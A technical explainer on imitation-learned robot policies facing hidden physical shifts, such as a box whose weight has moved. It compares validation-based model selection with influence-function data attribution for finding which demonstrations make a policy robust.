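# Using data attribution to find which training data makes a policy robust when deployment conditions change

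## Background: policies learned from demonstrations, changed conditions and data attribution

Many robots now learn a task by imitating recordings of it, and a set of recordings often contains more than one way of doing the task. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) studied a small example in which a robot arm has to put a box under a shelf. In 80 recordings the arm slides the box into place, and in another 40 it first picks the box up and sets it down in front of the shelf. Both ways work. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, which made sliding unreliable but left the box looking the same.

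Anyone who knew about the weight would have the robot lift, but usually nobody knows in advance. Every recording ends in success, and none is labelled with the conditions in which the same method would still work. In this example, the method that looks smoother is the one that fails. Data attribution methods estimate how a model's behaviour would change if someone removed or added particular training examples. For the box, they might trace the robot's failures to the recordings that caused them, so that an engineer can remove some of those recordings and train again.

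### Learning by imitation

The robot's *policy* is the model that turns its observations into its next actions. For the arm, the observation is a camera image and the action is a short sequence of target positions for the gripper. A *demonstration* is one recorded example of the task. A *strategy* is one of several ways of doing the task that appear in the demonstrations, such as sliding or lifting.

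*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions. Write $D$ for the set of demonstrations, $\xi$ for one of them, and $(s,a)$ for a single recorded step, where $s$ is the situation and $a$ is what the demonstrator did in it. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, the weights of a neural network. Training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{bc}}(\theta;D)=\frac{1}{|D|\,H}\sum_{\xi\in D}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\ell(s,a;\pi_\theta).$$

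Here $|D|$ is the number of demonstrations, $H$ is the number of steps in each (assumed equal to simplify the notation), and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch at one step. For policies that output probabilities, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the penalty as the negative log-likelihood, $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which is large when the policy assigns the demonstrated action a low probability. The main experiments in *CUPID* use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into an action. Their penalty measures the network's error in predicting the noise mixed into a demonstrated action during training.

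A loss of this kind measures only how closely the policy's actions match the demonstrators'. Suppose the policy chooses between the strategies in one decision at the first step, and let $q$ be its probability of sliding. With 80 sliding demonstrations and 40 lifting ones, the average penalty is $-\tfrac{2}{3}\log q-\tfrac{1}{3}\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q=\tfrac{2}{3}$. An ideal clone would slide two times in three, only because the demonstrators did. The policy that Agia and colleagues trained, however, slid the box every time.

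### Rollouts and return

We can tell whether a policy succeeds only by running it. One run in the environment is a *rollout*, written $\tau$. During a rollout, each action the robot takes affects the images it observes next. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that one early mistake can lead the robot into situations that the demonstrations hardly cover, where it is more likely to make another. A policy can therefore match the demonstrations closely at each step and still fail at the task.

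The *return* $R(\tau)$ is the score of a rollout, here $+1$ for success and $-1$ for failure. The *expected return* is the average over all the rollouts that the policy might produce:

$$J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi_\theta)}\,[R(\tau)].$$

With these two values, $J$ is a rescaled success rate. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, then $J=2p-1$. Twenty successes in 25 test runs give an estimate of $0.6$, and 25 failures give $-1$.

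Writing out the probability of a rollout makes it plain where changed conditions enter:

$$p(\tau\mid\pi_\theta)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The term $\rho_0$ describes the starting situations, and $T$, the *dynamics*, describes how the world responds to an action. Moving the weight inside the box changes $T$ but not the policy. The training loss $L_{\text{bc}}$ doesn't change either, because it doesn't contain $T$, so $J$ can fall sharply while the loss stays low.

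### Changes that no image reveals

A *distribution shift* is a difference between training and deployment conditions. *Nominal conditions* are those that match the training data. In his Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) warns that even "minor and seemingly indistinguishable shifts" can push a policy beyond the range in which its training data make it reliable.

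For the box, the main question is whether the shift is visible in the input. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*, classify changes by whether a single camera frame reveals them. A moved camera alters every frame, including the first, whereas a retuned controller, a delay or an extra load leaves the first frame unchanged, because these affect the image only through motion and the robot has not moved yet. They call the second kind an actuation shift, since it alters how a command turns into motion. The displaced weight is in the object rather than the arm, but it affects the policy in the same way, because the image is unchanged while $T$ is different.

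Such shifts can sharply reduce a policy's success rate. Liu and colleagues tested Cosmos-Policy, a robot policy built on a video-prediction model, in simulation without changing the camera. Tripling the stiffness of the arm's controller cut the policy's success on one set of tasks from 98% to 15%. A downward force of 30 newtons on the gripper, roughly the weight of three kilograms, cut it to 9%. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAda*, give everyday examples: a full mug looks like an empty one, and a block that looks wooden may be iron. Across eleven physical shifts, the five policies they tested succeeded 27.8% of the time on average. They also cite a benchmark on which randomising physical conditions lowered one policy's success from 91.8% to 44.2%, while changing only appearance and layout lowered it by at most 6 points. That comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of physics,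 since the physical condition also varied the table's geometry and the camera's position.

A policy can't be trained to recognise a change that its observations don't show. Given the same image, it returns the same distribution over actions, whatever is inside the box. *PhyDEX* (2026) deliberately creates this problem with 3D-printed cubes that look identical, one of which hides a metal insert near a corner. However many images of such cubes a training set contains, the network has no visible feature on which to base a rule like "lift when the weight is off-centre". Domain randomisation, which trains a policy across many random variants of the physics, has the same limitation. Liu and colleagues found that it did worse than the originally released policy on shifts absent from training. New demonstrations with the weight displaced could still help the box-tucking robot, but they could improve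 its opening move only by making it lift more often for all boxes, including ordinary ones.

The missing information arrives once the object starts to move, and a policy that keeps observing could in principle react, but by then it has already committed to its first actions. Results so far are modest. The method in *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) estimates a hidden centre of mass from brief contact, but succeeded only about 30% of the time in simulation when the weight lay where no demonstration had put it. Even an explicit hint may not be enough. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) examined vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large policies that take images and a written instruction. When the researchers made an object heavier and signalled this in words or in the picture, the lifting actions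 changed no more than they do between repeated runs, apart from some changes unrelated to the mass.

Another remedy is to leave the policy alone and correct its commands. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both do this, with considerable success, by measuring how the arm responds and rescaling the commands accordingly. Zhang and colleagues argue that under hidden physical shifts the plan is usually still right and only its execution is off. In the box task, however, the plan to slide is itself the weak point, and the demonstrations already contain an alternative, lifting, that does not depend on where the weight lies. A policy that always lifts therefore does not need to recognise where the weight is. A strategy is *robust* to a stated shift if it keeps working under that shift and *brittle* if it stops. Lifting is robust to a displaced weight, but could well be brittle if someone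 made the box too heavy for the gripper.

### Attribution as a counterfactual question

To get such a policy, an engineer has to change the mix of demonstrations, which requires knowing what each one contributes. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change without a given training point, and the field has framed the question this way since. A data attribution method gives every training example a score with respect to a chosen output of the model. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, judge the scores by how well they predict what would happen after training on a different subset of the data.

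The most direct way to measure an example's effect is *leave-one-out* retraining, which means training again without that example and comparing the results. This is impractical for robots. Agia and colleagues report that fine-tuning one large policy on tasks like the box took about 15 hours on two graphics cards. Leaving out each of the 120 demonstrations in turn would take 1,800 hours, or 75 days. Each of the 120 resulting policies would then need its own test runs on a real arm. With 25 runs per policy, the measured success rate moves in steps of four percentage points, which is probably too coarse to detect the effect of most single demonstrations.

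### The influence function

An *influence function* estimates the same change from the one policy already trained. Take $n$ training examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and parameters $\theta$ that minimise their average loss. Let $f(\theta)$ be the test quantity of interest, which may be the loss on a test example, the log-probability of an action, or anything else that varies smoothly with the parameters. Now add a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ to the loss of one example $z$ and ask how fast $f$ changes:

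$$\Psi_{\text{inf}}(z)=\left.\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\,H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- $\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)$ is the gradient of the example's own loss, the direction in parameter space along which that loss rises fastest. The minus sign at the front reverses it, so that extra weight on $z$ pulls the parameters towards a better fit to $z$.
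- $H_\theta$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It records how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move in each direction. Its inverse damps the pull where the rest of the data hold the parameters tightly and lets it through where they hold them loosely.
- $\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}$ is the gradient of the test quantity, laid out as a row. It converts the movement of the parameters into a change in $f$.

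The middle term, the inverse Hessian, can change whether a training example scores as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed the scores for a test image of a 7 with and without this term. Every training image of a 7 scored as helpful without it, but many scored as harmful once it was included. Similarity to the test case is therefore a poor substitute for influence, which matters when all the demonstrations of a task look much alike.

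Each example enters the average with weight $1/n$, so removing it amounts to setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$. That gives the leave-one-out reading:

$$f(\theta_{D\setminus z})-f(\theta_D)\;\approx\;-\frac{1}{n}\,\Psi_{\text{inf}}(z),$$

where $\theta_D$ stands for the parameters after training on all the data and $\theta_{D\setminus z}$ for those after training without $z$. Adding a new example gives the same expression with a plus sign.

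A model with one parameter illustrates how accurate the approximation is. Let the data be 1, 2, 3 and 6, let the loss of each point $x$ be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-x)^2$, and let $f$ be $\theta$ itself. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient of the loss at the point 6 is $3-6=-3$, so its influence is $+3$, and the formula predicts that removing it shifts the mean by $-\tfrac{3}{4}$. The mean actually shifts from 3 to 2, a change of $-1$. The prediction has the right sign but is only $(n-1)/n$ of the true size, so with 120 points the error would be below one per cent.

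A positive score marks a harmful training example if $f$ is a loss and a helpful one if $f$ is a return. The review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the loss convention.

The derivation assumes that $\theta$ minimises the training loss, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that $H_\theta$ is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks routinely break these conditions. Engineers stop training early, and the loss surface has directions that curve downwards, where the derivation no longer holds. The usual fix, as Zhu and Cangelosi describe it, is to replace $H_\theta$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, an approximation that never curves downwards, and add a small multiple of the identity matrix, so that $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ always exists. This guarantees that the scores can be computed, but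 not that they are right. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang removed each of the 500 most influential training points in turn and retrained, and the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual ones. For deep networks, Zhu and Cangelosi cite several studies that found discrepancies between the predictions and exact retraining.

The other obstacle is the size of $H_\theta$, which has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters. TRAK, by Park and colleagues, makes the calculation feasible by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix. This compresses the gradients to far fewer numbers while roughly preserving their inner products. Agia and colleagues use TRAK with 4,000 numbers per gradient, so the matrix they invert is 4,000 by 4,000 instead of millions by millions.

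### From failures back to demonstrations

When $f$ is the expected return $J$ and $z$ is a whole demonstration, Agia and colleagues call the score *performance influence*. It estimates the demonstration's effect on how well the policy performs. They claim that such scores, computed from rollouts under the shifted conditions, can identify the demonstrations behind a failure, even when the policy never succeeded in those rollouts. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach, with the same $\pm1$ return, to policies with billions of parameters. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also ranks demonstrations by influence but combines the scores of single steps differently.

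This approach is useful for hidden shifts because nobody has to describe the shift, model it or detect it in an image. The changed dynamics determine which rollouts fail, and the failures determine the signs of the returns. An engineer only needs to run the *base policy* (the one trained before any data is removed or added) under the new conditions and record how each run ends.

There are also reasons for doubt. The score is a derivative at the base policy, so it describes the effect of slightly reweighting one demonstration, whereas *curation* (removing or adding demonstrations) may change dozens at once. If every test run ends in a failed slide, the runs provide evidence against sliding but none in favour of lifting. The policy would then switch to lifting only because the evidence counts against sliding, which helps only if lifting works under the changed conditions.

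## What choosing a model by its validation score can and cannot find

Engineers usually deal with an unreliable policy through *validation-based selection*: they train several policies and keep the one that scores best on some check. The candidates may be checkpoints (copies of the network saved at intervals during training), runs with different random seeds, or different network designs. Selection ranks finished policies, whereas attribution ranks the demonstrations used to train one policy. Whether selection could find a box-tucking policy that lifts depends on which score the engineer uses.

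### Three scores and their costs

The easiest score to compute is the loss on *held-out demonstrations*, which are recordings set aside before training. Computing it doesn't require a robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) scored policies on 25 held-out recordings, which took about three minutes for a small policy and most of an hour for the largest. This is fast enough to compare every checkpoint of every run, and Cowling scored 700 intermediate checkpoints this way.

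Another score, the success rate in rollouts under nominal conditions, takes more work to measure. It requires the robot, a rule for what counts as success, and someone to reset the scene after each run. Comparing ten candidates with 25 rollouts each takes 250 resets, so engineers tend to use this score for a short list of finished policies.

Rollouts under the shift take about as much effort per run, but the engineer must also reproduce the deployment conditions beforehand. The engineer can do this for the box by moving the weight, but it may be impossible for a warehouse that will stock unknown products next year.

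### The box example in numbers

Suppose a policy slides the box with probability $q$, lifts it otherwise, and performs both movements perfectly. The held-out recordings have the same 2:1 mix of slides to lifts as the training demonstrations, so the held-out loss is again $-\tfrac{2}{3}\log q-\tfrac{1}{3}\log(1-q)$. When the weight is in its usual place, every rollout succeeds. If moving the weight makes every slide fail but doesn't affect lifting, the success rate is $1-q$.

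| Probability of sliding | Held-out loss | Nominal success | Success with displaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.637 | 100% | 33% |
| 1/3 | 0.868 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.05 | 2.01 | 100% | 95% |

The held-out loss ranks the three policies in exactly the wrong order, and nominal success doesn't distinguish them. Only the rollouts with the displaced weight rank them correctly.

Splitting the loss into two parts explains the reversal. If $w$ is the share of sliding among the held-out recordings, then

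$$L(q)=\Big[-w\log w-(1-w)\log(1-w)\Big]+\Big[w\log\tfrac{w}{q}+(1-w)\log\tfrac{1-w}{1-q}\Big].$$

The first bracket depends only on the recordings and equals 0.637 here. The second bracket is zero when $q=w$ and grows as the policy's mix moves away from the demonstrators' mix. Setting aside more recordings would only give a more precise estimate of the same quantity.

The loss isn't always this misleading. A policy that slides 95% of the time has a loss of 1.03, worse than the first two policies in the table, and it also succeeds less often than both under the shift, at 5%. A policy's distance from the demonstrators' mix has no fixed relation to its success once the weight has moved.

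An engineer could also change the held-out set. On lifting recordings alone, the three losses are in the right order, at 1.10, 0.41 and 0.05, but choosing that set requires already knowing that lifting is the answer. New demonstrations with the displaced weight would avoid this problem, because a person whose slides kept failing would presumably start lifting, but someone would have to reproduce the shift and record the task again.

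### Held-out loss and success on real tasks

Held-out loss can be a poor guide to a policy's success rate even when deployment conditions match training. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran 50 simulated rollouts for each checkpoint they evaluated in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, a study better known by the name of its software, robomimic. When they picked the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, or the last one, its success rate was 10% to 100% lower than the best checkpoint's.

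A larger held-out set did not help. With 30% of the recordings held out, the best checkpoint placed a square nut on a rod in 80.7% of attempts, while the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7%. On a task in which two arms pass a hammer between them, the best checkpoint succeeded in 64.0% of attempts and the lowest-loss checkpoint in 0.7%. The loss reached its minimum early in training, but the success rate kept rising long afterwards. The success rates of the best checkpoints are somewhat inflated, because the highest of about 40 noisy measurements tends to exceed the true rate. With 50 rollouts per checkpoint, this could explain perhaps 15 points of the nearly 80-point gap on the nut task.

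Newer kinds of policy have the same problem. Cowling trained four kinds on between 12 and 200 demonstrations of a robot arm picking up a ball, and compared their held-out scores with the results of 930 rollouts on the real arm. Because the policies' training losses are not on a common scale, Cowling mainly used *action error*, the average difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's. Within each kind of policy, lower error correlated with more success, but no more strongly than the number of training demonstrations did. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the correlation disappeared. Across kinds, the ranking by error was nearly the reverse of the ranking by success. A diffusion policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. The reversal is partly because Cowling measured error over different lengths of motion for different policies.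 The study also covers only one task on one arm.

In 96% of the diffusion policy's rollouts, the arm never left its starting position. The recordings began with a pause before the demonstrator moved, and the policy apparently learned to stay still. Held-out recordings can't contain this failure because the demonstrator always moved eventually, and staying still even counts as correct during the opening pause. Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, a change that nothing in the held-out scores had indicated a need for. Success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, while the held-out scores became slightly worse. The two sets of held-out scores come from different frames, so they are not strictly comparable.

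A shift in lighting also contributed to the problem. The room was dimmer during testing than during recording. With the same checkpoints, the arm started moving in 16 of 50 rollouts in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light.

The loss is harder to interpret for diffusion policies because it measures errors in predicted noise rather than in actions. In Cowling's runs, the held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, then rose to between 2.8 and 5.3 times that value. Meanwhile, the action error stayed roughly level or fell, by as much as 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run after a tenth of the planned training.

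A better error measure can recover much of the lost information. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, observe that most of a recording is free movement, where a policy can differ from the demonstrator without harm, while success depends on short moments such as a grasp. An AI agent marks those moments in the held-out videos, and the measure counts only the errors within them, after correcting for small differences in timing. Across 27 simulated policies, this improved the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would be perfect. When the policies differed only in how much data they had trained on, the correlation was +0.90 with the ordinary error, which ranked them almost backwards, and −0.70 with the new measure.

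Huang and colleagues also tested the measure under changed conditions, using held-out data that matched them. It ranked policies well when objects lay outside the area covered in training (−0.88). It was less accurate on tasks absent from training (−0.69), where the policy chosen with it had a success rate 12 percentage points below that of the best one available.

This refinement would not help the box-tucking policy, because the critical moment in a sliding demonstration is the contact with the box, which is where a policy that lifts differs most from the demonstrator. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "does not observe dynamics" and assumes that the training and validation demonstrations perform the task in a similar way. Cowling similarly points out that when the demonstrator could reasonably have done either of two things, a policy that does the other one is sometimes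 counted as wrong.

Cowling still recommends held-out action error for deciding when to stop training and for spotting broken runs. For one of the four policies, this error predicted success well (correlation −0.81) among rollouts in which the arm moved.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Nominal rollouts measure success directly, so they avoid the problems with the loss. But policies that succeed equally often in nominal rollouts can still behave very differently under other conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, they found that models differing only in arbitrary choices such as the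 random seed could behave quite differently once conditions changed.

In a robotic example from Cowling's results, four copies of one policy were trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds. Their held-out errors differed by only about 1%, but they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the model with the best held-out score has to rely on something that fails in deployment. The box example is a structural conflict if the engineer chooses by loss, because the lifting policy scores worse. If the engineer chooses by nominal success, it is a case of underspecification, because all three policies succeed every time. The engineer can then switch to lifting without reducing success under ordinary conditions, but needs some other evidence to pick it out from the three.

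D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests* for this, which are evaluations designed to test a particular behaviour, for example on shifted data or separate subgroups. Two models with similar average scores can differ more on the cases each handles worst. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares two false-news detectors with average accuracies of 91.58% and 91.63%. On their weakest topics, they scored 86.96% and 89.66%, respectively.

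*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed how much depends on the selection score by comparing three ways of choosing among image classifiers. Its testbed, DomainBed, trains a classifier on images from several sources, or domains, and tests it on a domain left out of training. The first selection method scores classifiers on held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and averages the accuracy on the omitted domains. The third uses images from the test domain itself, and the paper treats it as an oracle rather than a fair method.

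The differences were largest on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour helps to predict the label, but in a way that changes between domains. Invariant risk minimisation, a training method meant to ignore such unstable cues, reached 51.8% when the researchers selected models on the training domains, 36.3% when they left out one domain at a time, and 70.2% when they selected on the test domain. The candidates therefore included better models that the first two methods did not select. This is probably because the validation images contain the same misleading cue as the training images, as *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) explains.

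Across all seven datasets, however, selecting on the test domain raised the accuracy of ordinary training only from 67.0% to 68.9%. The choice of score mattered a lot where a cue changed its meaning, but little elsewhere. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that benchmarks like this one are no longer hard enough for large pretrained models, possibly because those models have already trained on similar images.

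Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's broader argument has held up better. Every selection method relies on an assumption about how the test conditions relate to the training conditions, and the training data can't confirm that assumption. For example, leaving out one domain at a time relies on the next change resembling the differences between the training domains. This method can't be used with the box demonstrations because they all come from one condition.

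### How far nominal success carries over

Recent robot policies succeed much less often when conditions change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 of them in simulation under 22 static shifts, set before the run begins, and 20 runtime shifts, introduced during it. The policies' success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% under nominal conditions, from 33.9% to 71.2% averaged over the static shifts, and from 35.3% to 81.8% averaged over the runtime shifts.

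Four of the policies are almost indistinguishable under nominal conditions:

| Policy | Nominal success | Average under static shifts | Average under runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |

An engineer who chose whichever of these four scored best under nominal conditions would get the one that performed worst under static shifts. Averages also obscure near-total failures. Under one static shift that affects how the robot carries out its actions, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded at most 5% of the time, while the other two succeeded 71.7% and 86.7% of the time.

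Still, a policy that is clearly better under nominal conditions is usually better under shifted ones too. Across all 17 policies, the rank correlation between nominal and shifted success, computed from the published averages, is about 0.77 for static shifts and 0.93 for runtime shifts.

Image classifiers show this pattern even more strongly. Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. After a standard rescaling of the axes, the points often fell close to a straight line. For 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. Changing a model's settings, the length of training or the amount of data moved the model along the line but rarely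 off it. Under shifts like these, choosing by ordinary validation accuracy works well.

Accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy on new data in Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images whose test images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Accuracy on familiar data was also an unreliable predictor under some artificial corruptions, such as random noise added to small photographs.

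The line plausibly appears when models differ mainly in general ability, and fades when equally able models rely on different features that the shift affects differently. This is a conjecture, since Miller and colleagues offer only a partial theory. The box example would clearly belong with Camelyon17, because all three policies score 100% in nominal conditions and between 33% and 95% under the shift.

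Some methods estimate a model's accuracy under changed conditions without labels for the new data. One measures how often several models agree on the new inputs, and *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that this agreement had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 with true accuracy on two image datasets. It is unlikely to help with the box, because the first camera image is the same wherever the weight lies, so the policies would agree about the opening move as often as they did before the change.

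### Selection under the shift, at its strongest

Validation works best when an engineer can reproduce the shift and test every candidate under it. With 25 rollouts for each of the three policies in the example, the standard errors of the success rates would be below ten percentage points, and the measured order would nearly always be correct. Such testing needs no gradients or approximations, and it measures the quantity the engineer cares about.

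The validation tests have to reproduce the shift the policy will face in deployment. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, Cosmos Policy had a success rate of 87.5% under one static shift and 99.2% under another, but only 12.9% when both occurred together. Choosing the highest-scoring of many policies also inflates the chosen policy's score. If ten policies each have a true success rate of 50% and are tested on 25 rollouts each, the highest score will be about 65% on average, so the chosen policy needs to be tested again on new rollouts.

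A harder problem is that selection can only return a policy that someone has already trained. The actual box-tucking policy always slid, and training with new random seeds might well produce more policies that always slide. Training candidates on random halves of the data would hardly help, because a random half of the 120 demonstrations contains about 40 slides and 20 lifts, and fewer than one in ten thousand halves contain more lifts than slides. If every candidate fails every rollout, the scores are all equal and give no indication of what to change.

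In LIBERO-Pro2.0, none of five tested policies succeeded more than 19.8% of the time when an obstacle blocked the usual path, so even perfect selection among them could do no better. LIBERO-Pro2.0 then trained one of the five further, with ten demonstrations on each of eight other tasks under a set of shifts that included obstacles. Its success with obstacles rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. The same training raised success under changed camera positions only from 8.1% to 20.8%, so adding new data does not guarantee a high success rate either.

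### Retraining on labelled strategies

If someone can label the strategies, the engineer can decide what to change more directly by sorting the 120 recordings into slides and lifts, training one policy on each group, and testing both with the displaced weight. Watching 120 short videos probably takes an afternoon. At about 15 hours per training run, two runs take 30 hours, compared with 1,800 for leave-one-out retraining.

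The groups differ in size, so a policy trained on 40 lifts might fail for lack of data. In Cowling's study, one kind of policy succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts after training on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after training on 100. It would be fairer to train one policy on 40 slides and another on 40 lifts, and to test both under nominal conditions as well as with the displaced weight. The nominal test helps distinguish a policy that has learned a brittle strategy, which succeeds nominally but fails with the displaced weight, from one that fails in both conditions and may just have learned badly. With 25 rollouts for each policy in each condition, the experiment takes 100 rollouts.

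In the box example, attribution saves little compute compared with labelling the data by strategy and retraining on each one. Agia and colleagues compute their scores from 25 rollouts of a single checkpoint, which takes about as much compute as training the policy, and the engineer must then retrain once and test the result. The total is roughly two training runs, the same as with labels. Retraining also measures the effect of a large change to the data, which attribution only estimates. When there are two obvious strategies, labelling and retraining is probably the better method.

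Attribution becomes more attractive as the number of strategies grows. With ten labelled strategies, testing each one alone would take ten training runs and 250 shifted rollouts in total, and there are 1,023 possible combinations of strategies to keep. Attribution would still need only one round of scoring and one retraining, although more complicated data may require more rollouts.

It also needs no labels, which matters most when nobody knows what to label. People sorting Cowling's recordings would probably have grouped them by how the arm approached the ball, not by how long it paused beforehand. Attribution could in principle draw attention to a feature like the pause, but a single score per demonstration would help only if some recordings had much longer pauses than others. If they all began with a similar pause, the engineer would need scores for individual steps.

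Attribution does not remove the need for evidence from the shifted conditions. Under nominal conditions the base policy succeeds by sliding, so those rollouts contain no evidence against sliding. Scores computed for the held-out loss would favour training data that keeps the policy close to the 2:1 mix. If an engineer can neither reproduce the displaced weight nor wait for failures in deployment, the scores give them no further reason to choose lifting.

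## Computing how much each demonstration contributes to success

Suppose an engineer has moved the weight inside the box, run the base policy 25 times and recorded how each run ended. Agia and colleagues combine such recordings with the demonstrations to score each demonstration. If the policy outputs probabilities, the engineer can derive a computable formula from the score's definition using only calculus. Diffusion policies need a substitution that is supported mainly by experiments.

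### Performance influence

For a demonstration $\xi$, let $\ell_{\text{traj}}(\xi)$ be the mismatch penalty averaged over its $H$ steps. The training loss $L_{\text{bc}}$ is then the average of $\ell_{\text{traj}}$ over all demonstrations. Now add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to the penalty of one demonstration. Its *performance influence* is the rate at which the expected return $J$ changes:

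$$\Psi_{\pi\text{-inf}}(\xi)=\left.\frac{dJ}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\,(\nabla_\theta J)^{\top}\,H_{\text{bc}}^{-1}\,g_\xi,$$

where $g_\xi$ is the gradient of $\ell_{\text{traj}}(\xi)$ and $H_{\text{bc}}$ is the Hessian of the training loss.

We can compute $H_{\text{bc}}$ and $g_\xi$ from the network and the demonstrations alone, but not $\nabla_\theta J$, the gradient of the return with respect to the network's weights. The return also depends on the dynamics $T$ and the success criterion, and we usually don't have a differentiable formula for either. Estimating the gradient by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the robot would take millions of experiments.

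One workaround is to choose a test quantity that is easy to differentiate. *Quality over Quantity* uses the loss on validation data and divides the gradients by their length to make the estimates more stable. In the box example, ordinary influence scores for this loss would be useless because every demonstration would score zero. The policy is already at the 2:1 mix, where the validation loss is lowest, so the gradient of that loss is zero.

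### Removing the unknown dynamics

Agia and colleagues keep $J$ and obtain its gradient with the *log-derivative trick*, which reinforcement-learning researchers have long used to train policies from trial and error. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$,

$$\nabla_\theta J=\int R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\,p(\tau\mid\pi_\theta)\,d\tau=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi_\theta)}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(\tau\mid\pi_\theta)\big].$$

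The logarithm turns the probability of a rollout into a sum, in which only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. The terms for the starting situation and the dynamics $T$ disappear when we differentiate, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The dynamics $T$ still determine which rollouts occur and how they end, so the engineer has to run the robot. But the engineer doesn't need to know or differentiate $T$, and the computation uses only the numerical value of each rollout's return.

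The remaining pieces form what Agia and colleagues call the *action influence*:

$$\Psi_{a\text{-inf}}\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)=-\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}\,H_{\text{bc}}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(s,a;\pi_\theta).$$

It estimates how extra weight on one demonstrated step $(s,a)$ would change the log-probability of one action $a'$ that the robot took in situation $s'$ during a rollout. Substituting it into the definition of performance influence gives the main result:

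$$\Psi_{\pi\text{-inf}}(\xi)=\frac{1}{H}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[R(\tau)\,C(\tau,\xi)\big],$$

where $C(\tau,\xi)$ is the total of the action influences over all pairs of one step from the rollout and one step from the demonstration.

A demonstration therefore scores well if it makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely or the actions in failed rollouts less likely. Action influence only links an action to the training data behind it, so the score also uses the return, which indicates whether the action was part of a successful rollout.

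Each step in a rollout is multiplied by the return of the whole rollout. If the arm approaches the box correctly and then jams it, the failure also counts against the good approach. These errors average out over enough rollouts, because the same approach also appears in successful ones, but they make the scores noisy when there are few rollouts.

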